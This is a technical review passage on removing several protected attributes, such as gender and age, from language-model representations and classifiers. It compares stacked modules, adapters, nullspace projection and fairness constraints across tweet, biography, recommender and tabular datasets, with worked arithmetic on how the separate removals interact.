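A network applies its layers one after another, so changes in different layers tend to multiply. Suppose a trace of gender passes through two layers, each multiplying it by a weight of 1. The gender module lowers the first weight to 0.5, and the age module lowers the second to 0.5. Either module alone halves the trace. Together they leave 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the trace, whereas adding their separate effects would leave none.

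Adding modules together can undo the removal when they change the same weight. If two modules each lower a weight from 1 to 0, adding both lowers it to −1. The trace of the attribute then returns at full strength with its sign reversed, and a probe can detect it as easily as before. This would not happen if gender and age were handled by separate parts of the network, but such parts may not exist. When Hauzenberger and colleagues repeated their training runs, the modules for the same attribute changed largely different weights.

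Researchers have studied the same problem under the name of task arithmetic, in which one adds the weight changes from training on several tasks to get a network that can do them all. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) explains its successes by a property called weight disentanglement. As *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) defines it, a network f has this property if, for any input x that belongs to task i,

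f(x; θ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ + αᵢτᵢ),

where each τ is the weight change for one task and each α is any number. In other words, the changes for the other tasks have no effect on this input. The condition suits tasks with separate inputs, such as reading road signs and reading handwriting. It is of little help here, because every tweet has an author with both a gender and an age, and both modules have to act on it.

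If weight changes are small enough, their effects on the representation add, because the network responds almost linearly to them. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that ordinary training changes the weights too much for this to hold, which causes interference. Forcing the network to stay linear reduces the interference, but *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* found that such networks did worse on the tasks overall. Even if the shifts in the representation add, the changes in leakage may not, because a probe's accuracy is not a linear function of the representation.

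### The two-module experiment

Hauzenberger and colleagues tested the modules on the PAN16 tweets, with two genders and five age bands. They measured leakage by a probe's balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy averaged over the groups, so chance is 50% for gender and 20% for age. They ran each version five times, and the table gives means and standard deviations for the post-hoc modules. The fourth row is the additive prediction.

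| Version | Gender probe | Age probe | Mention task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 70.4 ± 2.2 | 53.6 ± 3.2 | 93.5 ± 0.2 |
| Gender module | 57.0 ± 1.0 | 45.4 ± 1.3 | 93.7 ± 0.1 |
| Age module | 63.7 ± 0.9 | 31.7 ± 2.8 | 93.7 ± 0.1 |
| Both, if the effects added up | 50.3 | 23.5 | 93.9 |
| Both modules, stacked | 57.7 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 2.8 | 92.3 ± 0.6 |
| One module trained on both | 52.6 ± 2.2 | 30.9 ± 0.5 | 93.6 ± 0.1 |

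For stacked removal, the interaction I is 57.7 − 50.3 = +7.4 points for gender and 32.0 − 23.5 = +8.5 for age. For joint removal, it is +2.3 for gender and +7.4 for age. All four are positive, so more of each attribute remained than expected from the separate effects. Adversarial Scrubber found a negative interaction on the same corpus, perhaps because its separate removals had barely worked.

With five runs per version, treated as independent, the standard error of the stacked interaction is about 1.3 points for gender and 2.3 for age. Each interaction is well over three times its standard error. The joint interaction for age is also clear, but the one for gender, +2.3 with a standard error of 1.5, could easily be noise. These figures are rough because the stacked version reuses the modules that produced the separate results.

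The untreated age score may also be unreliable, which would affect every interaction calculated for age. Hauzenberger and colleagues got 53.6, but Kumar and colleagues got 42.3 ± 7.4 when they fine-tuned the same network on a PAN16 sample of the same size.

Stacked and joint removal differ mainly on gender. The gender probe scored 5.1 points lower after joint removal than after stacking, a difference of more than four standard errors, while the 1.1-point difference for age means little. Task accuracy was also 1.3 points lower with stacking than with joint removal. No module reduced task accuracy on its own, so the loss comes from combining them. Hauzenberger and colleagues conclude that the modules can be merged effectively, which is fair if the standard is that each module keeps its effect on its own attribute.

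### Shared information

The age module alone lowered the gender score by 6.7 points, but adding it to the gender module lowered that score no further. Similarly, the gender module alone lowered the age score by 8.2 points but had no further effect when added to the age module. This is what one would expect if the two modules remove the same cues.

Hauzenberger and colleagues suggest that gender and age are correlated in this dataset, but there is another possible explanation. They split the tweets at random, so their probes could probably predict both gender and age by recognising individual authors. A module that hides personal habits would then lower the probes' scores on both attributes, even if gender and age were unrelated. Testing the probes on new authors would distinguish the two explanations.

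The results for the parallel variant also fit the idea that the modules duplicate each other's work, because the spillover was almost complete. The gender module alone gave scores of 53.0 for gender and 32.2 for age, the age module alone gave 53.8 and 30.1, and the two stacked gave 52.8 and 30.2.

The other result comes from a version of the post-hoc modules without discriminators. It penalises the distance between the groups' average representations, after a transformation that makes more kinds of difference show up in the average. Removal was weak, and it hardly mattered which module was on:

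- The gender module gave 66.2 for gender and 46.2 for age.
- The age module gave 66.6 and 46.5.
- The two stacked gave 66.4 and 46.6, where the sum predicts 62.4 and 39.1.

Much of this drop may come from the additional training that any module involves and have nothing to do with either attribute. A module trained with only the task and sparsity losses would show how much, but the experiment did not include one.

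### The chance floor

The other reason for less-than-additive results is that random guessing scores 50% on gender, and no removal can push a probe's score meaningfully lower. If each module alone takes the score most of the way to 50%, combining them cannot lower it by the sum of their separate effects.

Hauzenberger and colleagues used an earlier method, DiffPrun, as a baseline. It puts the task and the removal into a single sparse set of weight changes, so attributes can be removed separately or jointly, but there are no separate removal modules to add together. The probes scored 76.1 for gender and 62.4 for age with no removal, 56.3 and 48.5 after removing gender, and 64.5 and 34.1 after removing age. Adding the two separate effects gives a prediction of 56.3 + 64.5 − 76.1 = 44.7 for gender, which is below chance, and 20.2 for age, which is almost at chance. Joint removal gave 54.7 and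 29.7, so I, the joint score minus the prediction, is +10.0 for gender and +9.5 for age. Of the 10.0 points for gender, 5.3 are the gap between the prediction and chance (50).

Applying the multiplicative scale to points above chance can avoid the problem, because the prediction then never drops below chance. For DiffPrun, gender leakage is 26.1 points above chance without removal, 6.3 after gender removal and 14.5 after age removal. The predicted leakage with both modules is 6.3 × 14.5 / 26.1 = 3.5 points above chance, or a score of 53.5.

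| Version | Gender: additive | Gender: multiplicative | Gender: measured | Age: additive | Age: multiplicative | Age: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModDiffy, stacked | 50.3 | 54.7 | 57.7 | 23.5 | 28.8 | 32.0 |
| ModDiffy, joint | 50.3 | 54.7 | 52.6 | 23.5 | 28.8 | 30.9 |
| DiffPrun, joint | 44.7 | 53.5 | 54.7 | 20.2 | 29.5 | 29.7 |

On this scale DiffPrun's interactions shrink to +1.2 and +0.2, well within the noise. Its two removals therefore look independent here, although they look strongly antagonistic on the other scale, which uses the same eight numbers. The two interactions for ModDiffy's joint removal now have opposite signs, −2.1 and +2.1, and each is about twice its standard error. Only the stacked gender result still differs clearly from the prediction. It is 3.0 points higher, which is more than four standard errors.

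The floor also can't explain the results in BERT-Mini, a network with about a tenth as many weights. There the post-hoc gender module lowered the gender score from 64.8 to 55.7, but adding the age module raised it to 59.3. Similarly, the age module lowered the age score from 46.8 to 34.8, but the score rose to 37.3 with both modules. Both increases are several standard errors in size. Stacking undid part of what each module had achieved on its own attribute, as in the example where two changes to one weight overshoot. Modules in BERT-Mini could change up to 5% of the weights instead of 1%, so they may have changed the same weights more often. A single module trained on both attributes did better than the stacked pair, scoring 56.7 for gender and 35.1 for age.

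### Adapters and dials on the same tweets

Kumar and colleagues' method, DAM (Debiasing with Adapter Modules), leaves BERT unchanged and attaches adapters, small networks that transform a layer's output. One adapter learns the task, and each of the others learns only to keep a discriminator from predicting one protected attribute. A fusion layer then mixes the adapters' outputs in proportions that depend on the input.

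On BERT-Base, over three runs, leakage with a plain task adapter was 70.0 for gender and 42.9 for age. With DAM, gender and age leakage were 52.8 and 28.1 when removing gender, 59.2 and 21.2 when removing age, and 51.6 and 22.0 when removing both. If the reductions from the two separate removals added up, leakage would be 41.9 and 6.4, both far below chance. Removing both attributes brought each within two points of chance, so these results could not show a helpful interaction even if one existed.

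DAM did better here than ModDiffy's stacked modules, but it combines its adapters with a fusion layer trained on the task loss and all the debiasing losses together. This joint training can correct conflicts between the adapters, but a developer who wants a new combination has to train a new fusion layer. The fusion layer may also do much of the removal itself, since it gave the task adapter nearly all the weight and the debiasing adapters almost none.

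Joint training can also remove an attribute less completely than training against that attribute alone. When Kumar and colleagues trained all of BERT-Mini's weights against gender and age at once, the gender probe scored 59.1, compared with 54.6 after removing only gender and 57.3 after removing only age. They describe this as forgetting, where training against one attribute undoes some of the training against the other.

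The gate adapter, or ConGater, gives each attribute a dial in place of a switch. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues introduced it in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*. A small network looks at the representation and computes a gate for each number in it, and the adapter multiplies the number by its gate:

g = 1 − log₂(1 + ω) / (1 + eˣ),

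where x is the small network's output and ω is the dial. At ω = 0 every gate is 1 and the representation passes through unchanged. At ω = 1 the gates can take any value between 0 and 1. For two attributes, ConGater multiplies the gates. If the gender gate lets through half of a number and the age gate lets through 0.4 of it, one fifth remains.

In BERT-Mini, turning either dial also changed how much the other attribute leaked. One of the settings that best hid both attributes had the age dial fully on and the gender dial at only 0.1, which by the formula applies 14% of the full gender gate. Gender removal therefore had little to add once age removal was at full strength. Masoudian and colleagues call the two-attribute results preliminary.

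### Beyond one dataset and two attributes

Hauzenberger and colleagues warn that their stacking results come from one dataset with two attributes, because they lacked suitable data for more. They also measured only what a probe can recover, and leave the effect on other kinds of fairness to future work. ConGater's results are a reason to measure more than that. Its accuracy on the tweets barely changed as the dials were turned, yet individual predictions flipped. For example, the classifier correctly detected a mention in one man's tweet, but got it wrong once the gender dial was high enough. Masoudian and colleagues also found that lower leakage did not reliably narrow the gaps in true positive rate.

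*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) measures decisions, but its weight changes come from training on particular groups and do not remove an attribute. Adding the weight changes for other groups left accuracy for Native Americans mostly unchanged but could worsen the fairness measures.

*Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) removed gender and age from a film recommender that represents each of 6,040 users by their viewing history. By contrast with the leakage seen elsewhere, removing one attribute had almost no effect on the other. Removing gender lowered the gender probe's score from 69.8 to 59.1 and left the average error in guessing age at 14.5% of the age scale. Removing age raised that error to 17.1% and left the gender score at 69.3. Adding the separate effects predicts 58.6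 and 17.2% for joint removal, which gave 57.1 and 16.9%. Both results are well within one standard deviation of the prediction, so the effects added up, as they should if the two removals delete different information. The comparison slightly favours joint removal, because its best result was chosen from 25 combinations of strengths, compared with five strengths for separate removal.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, remove up to three attributes (gender, age and occupation). Their method makes one copy of a recommender's user representations per attribute, removes that attribute from its copy, and takes a weighted average of the copies. For each new combination of attributes, it relearns only the weights. In the toy example from the first section, an equal average of the gender-free and age-free copies would put women's texts 0.4 from the centre, which is better than the 0.6 from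 stacking, but a probe could still tell women from men. Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the average can be than a joint optimum, but the limit grows with the number of attributes and does not imply that the remaining leakage is small.

In their tests, removing attributes one after another cut the probes' accuracy by 25% for one attribute, 23% for two and 14% for three. They suggest that removing a later attribute may restore information about an earlier one. LEGO cut accuracy by more, about 28%, 29% and 24% on the same two film datasets. It was also less effective once the third attribute, occupation, was added, so some of the decline probably comes from occupation being harder to hide. The results give only one score for each set of attributes, so readers cannot calculate an interaction for gender or age.

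The most favourable reports on combining modules concern image generators, where the aim is balanced output and leakage is not a concern. *LightFair* (2025) loads separately trained gender and race modules, much as ModDiffy does, and reports excellent balance across six combined groups such as Black women and Asian men. *EquiSteer* (2026) steers gender, race, age and body type in the same image and finds that no attribute gets materially worse when others are added. But it measures the gaps for each attribute separately, so a generator could draw the youngest of its three age groups entirely as women, the oldest entirely as men and the middle one half and half, and still score perfectly on gender and age.

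Other papers expect the modules to interfere with each other and try to prevent it. *FairGen* (2024) warns that the adapter trained last can degrade the earlier ones, and adds a penalty that pushes the adapters' weights into perpendicular directions. *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (2026) argues that separate goals for each attribute become harder to meet together as their number grows, so it replaces them with a single target built from the bias the attributes share. That would suit the tweets, where the two modules seem to have removed much the same thing, better than the film recommender, where they did not. With a single target, it is also no longer possible to remove gender for one input and age for the next.

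## Hate speech and biographies: projecting out several attributes

Projection deletes chosen directions from a network's finished representation without changing its weights. Simple arithmetic is enough to tell when the effects of two deletions add up, whereas interactions between weight changes are hard to predict. Subramanian and colleagues used projection to remove several attributes at once from classifiers of hate speech and biographies. True positive rates became somewhat more even across groups on average, but in one case the largest gap for any single group grew. Training the classifiers to keep those gaps small worked better.

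### Deleting one direction after another

The standard method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It uses linear classifiers. The weights of such a classifier define a direction, and its score for a text depends only on how far the text lies along it. To remove gender, INLP repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender, and scale its direction w to length 1.
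2. Replace every representation h with h − (w·h)w, which subtracts the part of h that lies along w. That classifier now gives every text the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and delete its direction too. Stop when no linear classifier beats always guessing the larger group.

The removal has to be repeated because many directions carry some trace of gender. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on lists of numbers that represent single words. At first, a linear classifier could separate female-associated from male-associated words perfectly. After they deleted ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", it still got 80.7% right. Deleting ten learned directions lowered this to 54.4%, and 35 rounds of INLP lowered it to 49.3%. However, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, since INLP hides an attribute only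 from linear classifiers.

They also applied INLP to almost 400,000 online biographies, which a classifier used to predict which of 28 professions each person had. After 300 rounds on BERT's 768-number representations, the typical gender gap in true positive rate fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. In each round, they trained the gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, because gender can be detectable among nurses, for example, even when it isn't detectable in the data as a whole.

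Each new direction in INLP is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because the data no longer vary along the deleted directions. Deleting the directions one at a time therefore gives the same result as deleting them all at once. The two results can differ if a developer learns gender and age directions separately from the original representations and then deletes both sets.

### What two deletions do to a score

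Suppose a text has the representation x = (1, 1, 1), gender lies along g = (1, 0, 0), and age lies along a = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A hate-speech classifier with weights (0.5, 1, 1) gives this text a score of 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5.

| Removal | Representation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 2.5 |
| Gender only | (0, 1, 1) | 2.0 |
| Age only | (0.16, −0.12, 1) | 0.96 |
| Gender, then the original age direction | (−0.48, 0.36, 1) | 1.12 |
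| Joint | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 |

In the fourth row, deleting gender first gives (0, 1, 1), which has a component of 0.8 along a. Subtracting 0.8a = (0.48, 0.64, 0) leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 1). The text again has a component along the gender direction, so a gender classifier trained before the removals would respond to it. A newly trained probe would learn nothing new about gender from this −0.48, because it comes from the text's second number, but the probe could still detect age. As in the toy example in the first section, the attribute deleted second leaves a trace of 0.48.

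Removing the gender direction g and the age direction a together deletes everything in the plane that contains them, leaving (0, 0, 1). Removing gender first and then relearning the age direction gives the same result here, because the remaining part of a points along (0, 1, 0), perpendicular to g.

If the separate effects on the score added up, removing both attributes would give 2.0 + 0.96 − 2.5 = 0.46. Joint removal gives 1.0, an interaction of +0.54. If the classifier flags any text that scores above 0.7, it flags this text after joint removal, even though the additive prediction is below the threshold.

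The overlap between the directions causes the discrepancy. With c for the classifier's weights, the score after deleting gender and then the original age direction is

c·x − (g·x)(c·g) − (a·x)(c·a) + (g·x)(g·a)(c·a).

The first three terms are the additive prediction. The last is the interaction, here 1 × 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66, which is the difference between 1.12 and 0.46. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular (g·a = 0). Joint removal then gives the same result as removing one after the other, and the effects on the score add up exactly.

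Even when the effects on scores add up, the effects on decisions may not. If age lay along (0, 1, 0), the scores would be additive: 2.5 with no removal, 2.0 without gender, 1.5 without age and 1.0 without either. But with a threshold of 1.2, the text would be cleared only if both attributes were removed. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

### How much real directions overlap

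Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, applied INLP-style removal to face photographs that the image model CLIP had encoded as lists of 512 numbers. They removed race, gender and age one at a time and probed for all three after each removal. The table gives the linear probes' accuracy in percent.

| Directions deleted | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 94.7 | 60.2 |
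| Ten for gender | 71.5 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| Ten for race | 19.1 | 68.3 | 47.5 |
| Five for age | 69.6 | 94.0 | 30.0 |
| Ten for age | 30.8 | 55.5 | 29.6 |

Removing gender barely affected the other two attributes, but deleting ten age directions hid gender slightly better than deleting ten gender directions did.

Some of the apparent spillover between attributes may come from running INLP for too long, rather than from overlap between age and gender. Removing the first five age directions halved the age score and barely changed the gender score. Removing the next five lowered the age score by only 0.4 points but the gender score by 38.5. These later directions probably carried mostly other information, because little age signal was left for the classifiers to find. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports the same problem in word representations, where most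 of INLP's effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. A single well-chosen projection gave comparable protection and disturbed the other information less.

In word representations, though, some of the overlap is real. Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, found that the directions for different social categories overlap. They also point out that some stereotypes attach only to a combined group. For example, people associate "hair weaves" with African American women, but not with African Americans or women in general. Removing race and gender one at a time may leave these associations.

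### Which groups to name

A developer removing several attributes has to decide which groups the removal should cover. Subramanian and colleagues compared using only marginal groups (defined by one attribute), only full combinations of attributes, and all groups, including partial combinations. Their hate-speech data has four two-valued attributes, so these options give 8, 16 and 80 groups.

They extended INLP to several attributes by training a linear classifier for each distinction and deleting all the classifiers' directions together. This leaves the intersection of the classifiers' nullspaces, where a nullspace is the set of points that a classifier scores as zero. In the worked example, removing g and a leaves only the third axis. The classifiers can be trained in parallel because their directions need not be perpendicular.

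This quickly removes much of the representation. With 80 groups, each round deletes 80 directions, and the hate-speech classifier's performance dropped drastically after four rounds. Subramanian and colleagues therefore deleted only the principal component in each round, the single direction that best fits all the classifiers' directions. For g and a, that direction lies midway between them, at about (0.89, 0.45, 0). Deleting it shortens both from length 1 to 0.45. What remains of them lies on one line, so a second round can delete both. On hate speech, deleting only the principal component gave a much better balance between performance and fairness.

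Eighty directions were probably far more than necessary. A linear classifier cannot recover the groups once they all have the same average representation. The averages of the 16 full combinations can differ along at most 15 directions, and the other groups are made up of these 16, so they add none. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that finds and deletes such directions without repeated training. It also corrects Ravfogel and colleagues' claim that perpendicular projection is the least damaging way to delete a direction. An erasure must send certain directions to zero, but the points can still land in different places, and a slanted projection usually moves them less than a perpendicular one.

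Subramanian and colleagues compared INLP with constrained training, which does not try to hide the attributes. It trains the classifier for accuracy while limiting the gap for each group:

γ |TPR(group) − TPR(everyone)| ≤ ν.

TPR is the true positive rate and ν is the limit. The factor γ is the group's size divided by its number of positive examples, so it is larger for groups with a smaller share of positives. If ν is 0.1, the TPR of a group whose tweets are half hateful may deviate by 5 percentage points, while that of a group with one hateful tweet in ten may deviate by only 1. Another version that was tested sets γ to 1 for every group. Training alternates between adjusting the classifier to reduce its errors plus a weighted sum of the violations, and raising the weights for groups that exceed their limit.

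### Tweets labelled by their authors' faces

The hate-speech data come from *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* by Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), who added each Twitter user's age, gender, race and country to existing collections of tweets. To avoid labels that depended on the text, they inferred age, gender and race from profile photos with Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, and took the country from the profile's location. They then reduced each attribute to two values: up to or over the median age of 29, female or male, white or non-white, and inside or outside the United States. Subramanian and colleagues kept the English tweets with all four labels, about 23,000 for training and 5,000 for testing.

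Huang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check the Face++ labels of 50 English-language users. The crowdworkers agreed with 86% of the age labels, 90% of the race labels and 94% of the gender labels. If the errors are independent, all three labels are right for only 73% of users. Labels for groups that combine attributes are less reliable than labels for groups defined by one attribute, and the errors probably make real differences between combined groups look smaller.

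Removing race from this classifier may also remove information it needs. Huang and colleagues note that whether a slur counts as hate speech depends partly on the race of the person using it.

The second task was to tell nurses from surgeons by their biographies, with gender and economic status as the protected attributes. Subramanian and colleagues labelled each person as living in a wealthy country or elsewhere, based on the places and institutions named in the biography's first sentence. These labels were 93% accurate in a manual check of over 200 biographies.

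### Projection against constraints

The average violation is the mean gap, over all groups, between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate. The maximum violation is the largest such gap. For each method, the table shows test results for the version with the lowest average violation on development data among those that lost at most 5% of performance. F1 scores are in percent and violations are in percentage points.

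| Version | Hate speech: F1 | Average | Maximum | Biographies: F1 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80.6 | 10.2 | 33.8 | 95.5 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| INLP, marginal groups | 76.3 | 7.9 | 33.3 | 94.9 | 8.7 | 29.1 |
| INLP, full combinations | 78.5 | 8.3 | 31.2 | 95.6 | 9.0 | 31.3 |
| INLP, all groups | 77.8 | 8.6 | 45.3 | 91.7 | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Constraints, marginal groups | 77.7 | 4.8 | 23.0 | 95.3 | 4.1 | 13.4 |
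| Constraints, full combinations | 77.2 | 6.3 | 25.4 | 94.9 | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| Constraints, all groups | 75.9 | 5.9 | 13.5 | 95.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |

On hate speech, INLP over all groups lowered the average violation from 10.2 to 8.6 points but raised the maximum from 33.8 to 45.3. The selection procedure used only the average, so it could pick a version that treated one group very differently. When Subramanian and colleagues allowed a 10% loss of performance, the maximum for this method was 19.9. This 25-point difference between neighbouring settings suggests that chance has a large effect on the maximum, which is plausible because the maximum depends on one group, often a small one.

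Constraints gave a lower average violation than INLP in every matching comparison, partly because they target that quantity, whereas INLP tries to hide the attributes. These aims conflict in the biographies, where 87% of the nurses are women and 90% of the surgeons are men. If the professions are equally common, a perfect classifier would label 90% of the women and 13% of the men as nurses. It would have no gap in true positive rate, but its decisions would reveal most people's gender. If the representation hid gender, the classifier would have to label the same share of women and men as nurses, and its accuracy could be at most about 63%. INLP's F1 scores of 92% to 96% therefore show that the chosen versions had not hidden gender.

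On hate speech, constraints on all groups gave the lowest maximum violation, but constraints on marginal groups alone gave the lowest average, at 4.8 points against 5.9, and at 3.1 against 4.7 when a 10% loss was allowed. Subramanian and colleagues say that constraints on all groups also gave the lowest average, which doesn't match their own figures. On biographies, marginal constraints gave both the lowest maximum and the lowest average when a 5% loss was allowed. At 10%, they gave the lowest maximum and tied for the lowest average, with a higher F1 score.

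They also conclude that naming combined groups helps INLP in particular. The plots of performance against fairness support this for biographies. The hate-speech results at the 10% setting support it too, with INLP's average violation at 7.6 points for marginal groups, 6.4 for full combinations and 5.4 for all groups. At the 5% setting, however, INLP had its lowest average violation with marginal groups on both tasks.

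Marginal constraints probably succeed because they involve fewer, larger groups. A limit on a group's rate in training is more likely to hold on new data when the group is large. But marginal constraints can miss a badly treated combined group. On hate speech, allowing a larger loss of performance lowered their average violation from 4.8 to 3.1 points but raised the maximum from 23.0 to 27.4. Constraints on all groups kept the maximum at 15.0 or below.

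These experiments compare ways of naming groups. Every treated version targeted all the attributes at once, so the results cannot show whether the separate effects of removing, for example, gender and age add up to the effect of removing both.

### Smaller gaps with nobody better off

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, tested the extended version of INLP and three other fairness methods on the same hate-speech data, on photographs and on medical survey answers. As they increased the number of protected attributes, results for the worst-off group got worse under every method. The fairness methods generally matched or beat an untreated classifier with one or two attributes, but their advantage mostly disappeared with three or more. On photographs, the best method's lead for the worst-off group fell from 0.26 with one attribute to 0.03 with four.

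A method can also shrink the gap between groups by treating the best-off group worse, which philosophers call levelling down. On the photographs, where the task was to detect a smile, one method raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best-off group and from 36% to 39% for the worst-off. Both groups were worse off, but the usual measure of unfairness between combined groups improved from 0.36 to 0.34 because it only compares the best group's success rate with the worst group's. INLP did not help much either, lowering the worst-off group's false positive rate from 36% to 34% on the photographs and from 50% to 49% on survey answers about anxiety. Both changes were within the variation between runs.

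The violations that Subramanian and colleagues measured have the same weakness, since a group's gap also shrinks if the classifier misses more hate speech by everyone else. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a measure that combines the gap between groups with the worst-off group's error rate. They leave developers to choose how much weight to give each part, but recommend favouring the worst-off group where mistakes harm some groups more than others.

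### Age and gender from a survey

*Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) describes a later experiment on tweets by people who had given their age and gender in a survey, so neither had to be guessed from faces. After filtering, the dataset had just over 3,000 tweets by 817 people. The researchers joined each tweet to as many as ten others by the same person to strengthen the signal, and trained a linear model to predict how positive it was on a scale from 1 to 5. The attribute to remove was the combination of gender and three age groups.

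The AMSAL method is for cases where a developer knows which attribute values occur in the data but not which text each value belongs to. It starts with a random matching of values to texts and then alternates between two steps. The first step finds the directions in which texts and attributes vary together most strongly under the current matching, and the second rematches texts and values to strengthen that relationship. Finally, AMSAL removes those directions from the texts using an earlier method called SAL.

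| Version | Average error | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.745 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| INLP, true attributes known | 0.723 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| SAL, true attributes known | 0.757 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| AMSAL, matching unknown | 0.754 | 0.026 | 0.002 |

The gaps are based on how errors in each group deviate from that group's average error. INLP narrowed the age gap but widened the gender gap, while SAL and AMSAL narrowed both. I would not read much into these differences, which amount to a few thousandths of a point on the rating scale. AMSAL also did slightly better than SAL with the true attributes, which is hard to explain except by chance. The experiment did not include a version with only age or only gender removed, so it cannot show an interaction either.

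Shao and colleagues also compared SAL and INLP on the biographies with 28 professions. SAL kept accuracy at 79% but narrowed the gender gap only from 20 to 18 points, while INLP narrowed it to 8 points but cut accuracy to 68%. SAL removed at most six directions in any of their experiments, so the number of directions removed seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

AMSAL failed on tweets when the task was to predict sentiment and the protected attribute was race. Sentiment and race each split the data in half, and AMSAL's matching mostly tracked sentiment instead of race. AMSAL therefore removed the information needed to predict sentiment, and accuracy fell from 77% to 52%.

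### Hiding attributes from nonlinear probes

INLP leaves traces that nonlinear probes can find. Akbari and colleagues compared earlier removal methods, including INLP, on biographies represented by BERT. They found that even after the best of these methods, gender was still predictable at 8 points above chance with an unmodified BERT and 14 points above chance with a BERT trained further on professions.

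Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, kept projection but changed how to choose it. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a subspace in which the whole distribution of women's representations matches that of men's, where linear erasure only matches the averages. It works best after LEACE has removed the linear traces. The developer decides how many dimensions to keep:

- With all 768 dimensions and no removal, a nonlinear probe got gender right for 99.4% of biographies, and a classifier got the profession right for 80.0%.
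- With 150 dimensions, these figures were 55.9% and 65.5%.
- With 50 dimensions, both were 54.1%. Always guessing the larger gender would score 53.5%.

Decisions also became more equal, but a gap remained. The typical gender gap in true positive rate fell from 15.6 points to 10.6 with 250 dimensions and to 8.2 with 50.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy must be lost. Akbari and colleagues found that their method, Obliviator, could erase gender from the representations of DeepSeek, a newer language model, with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. They suggest that the loss reflects how a particular model has mixed gender with profession, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That can explain why the loss differs between models, but some of it has to come from the data. Whenever women and men are distributed differently across professions, no classifier can predict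 profession perfectly from a representation that completely hides gender, as with the nurses and surgeons.

The loss of accuracy has since fallen further. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham train an encoder to produce a representation that is independent of gender, along with a decoder that must rebuild the original from that representation and the person's gender. This pushes the encoder to keep everything except gender. When gender could be predicted with about 56% accuracy, their method kept 74% accuracy on professions, while Obliviator kept 56% without using profession labels and 61% with them. They prove that such a method can remove an attribute and lose nothing else if the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping.

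All these results are for one attribute at a time. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest extending LEOPARD to several attributes by summing a separate matching penalty for each. The penalties would make women's representations resemble men's and older people's resemble younger people's, but they would not require older women's to resemble older men's. Treating each combined group, such as older women, as one value of a single attribute would require this, and LEOPARD already handles attributes with more than two values. But each group would then need enough texts to estimate its whole distribution, which is harder than estimating an average.

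## Tabular classifiers: when fixing one attribute worsens another

Banks, courts and hospitals often classify people using tables with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as income or past convictions. Fairness methods for tables mostly try to narrow gaps in decisions between groups rather than hide an attribute, so researchers look for side effects in the decisions. Narrowing the gap for one attribute can widen the gap for another, whereas with tweets, removing one attribute usually hid the other somewhat too. How often the other gap widens depends heavily on the method.

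### Eleven methods on five datasets

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 fairness methods on five datasets. The datasets are used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 (Adult), a defendant will reoffend (Compas), a customer will miss payments (Default), or a person will use much healthcare (Mep15 and Mep16). The protected attributes are sex and age in Default, and sex and race in the others. They trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, support vector machine, random forest and neural network) and measured gaps in selection rate, in true positive rate, and in the average of the true and false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people who do not merit selection but are selected.

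They applied each method to one attribute and then measured the gaps for the other. This gave 120 scenarios per method, one for each combination of 10 pairs of dataset and treated attribute, 4 models and 3 kinds of gap. They ran each scenario on 20 random splits of the data and counted it as a loss of fairness if the average gap for the untreated attribute grew at all. Across all methods, this happened in 57.5% of scenarios. The worst method was Fair-SMOTE, at 88.3%, a figure the paper's abstract also mentions.

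The table gives percentages of scenarios. A loss is "clear" if it is statistically significant and a randomly picked treated run has a larger gap than a randomly picked untreated run at least 71% of the time. The last column comes from a separate test in which the methods treated both attributes at once.

| Method | What it does | Untreated attribute: any loss | Untreated attribute: clear loss | Both treated: combined groups fairer |
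|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic people to balance the training data | 88.3 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| Reject Option Classification | Changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group | 85.0 | 68.3 | 6.7 |
| Meta Fair Classifier | Optimises fairness during training | 81.7 | 69.2 | 28.3 |
| Prejudice Remover | Penalises reliance on the attribute during training | 70.8 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
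| Adversarial Debiasing | Trains against an adversary that guesses the attribute | 64.2 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
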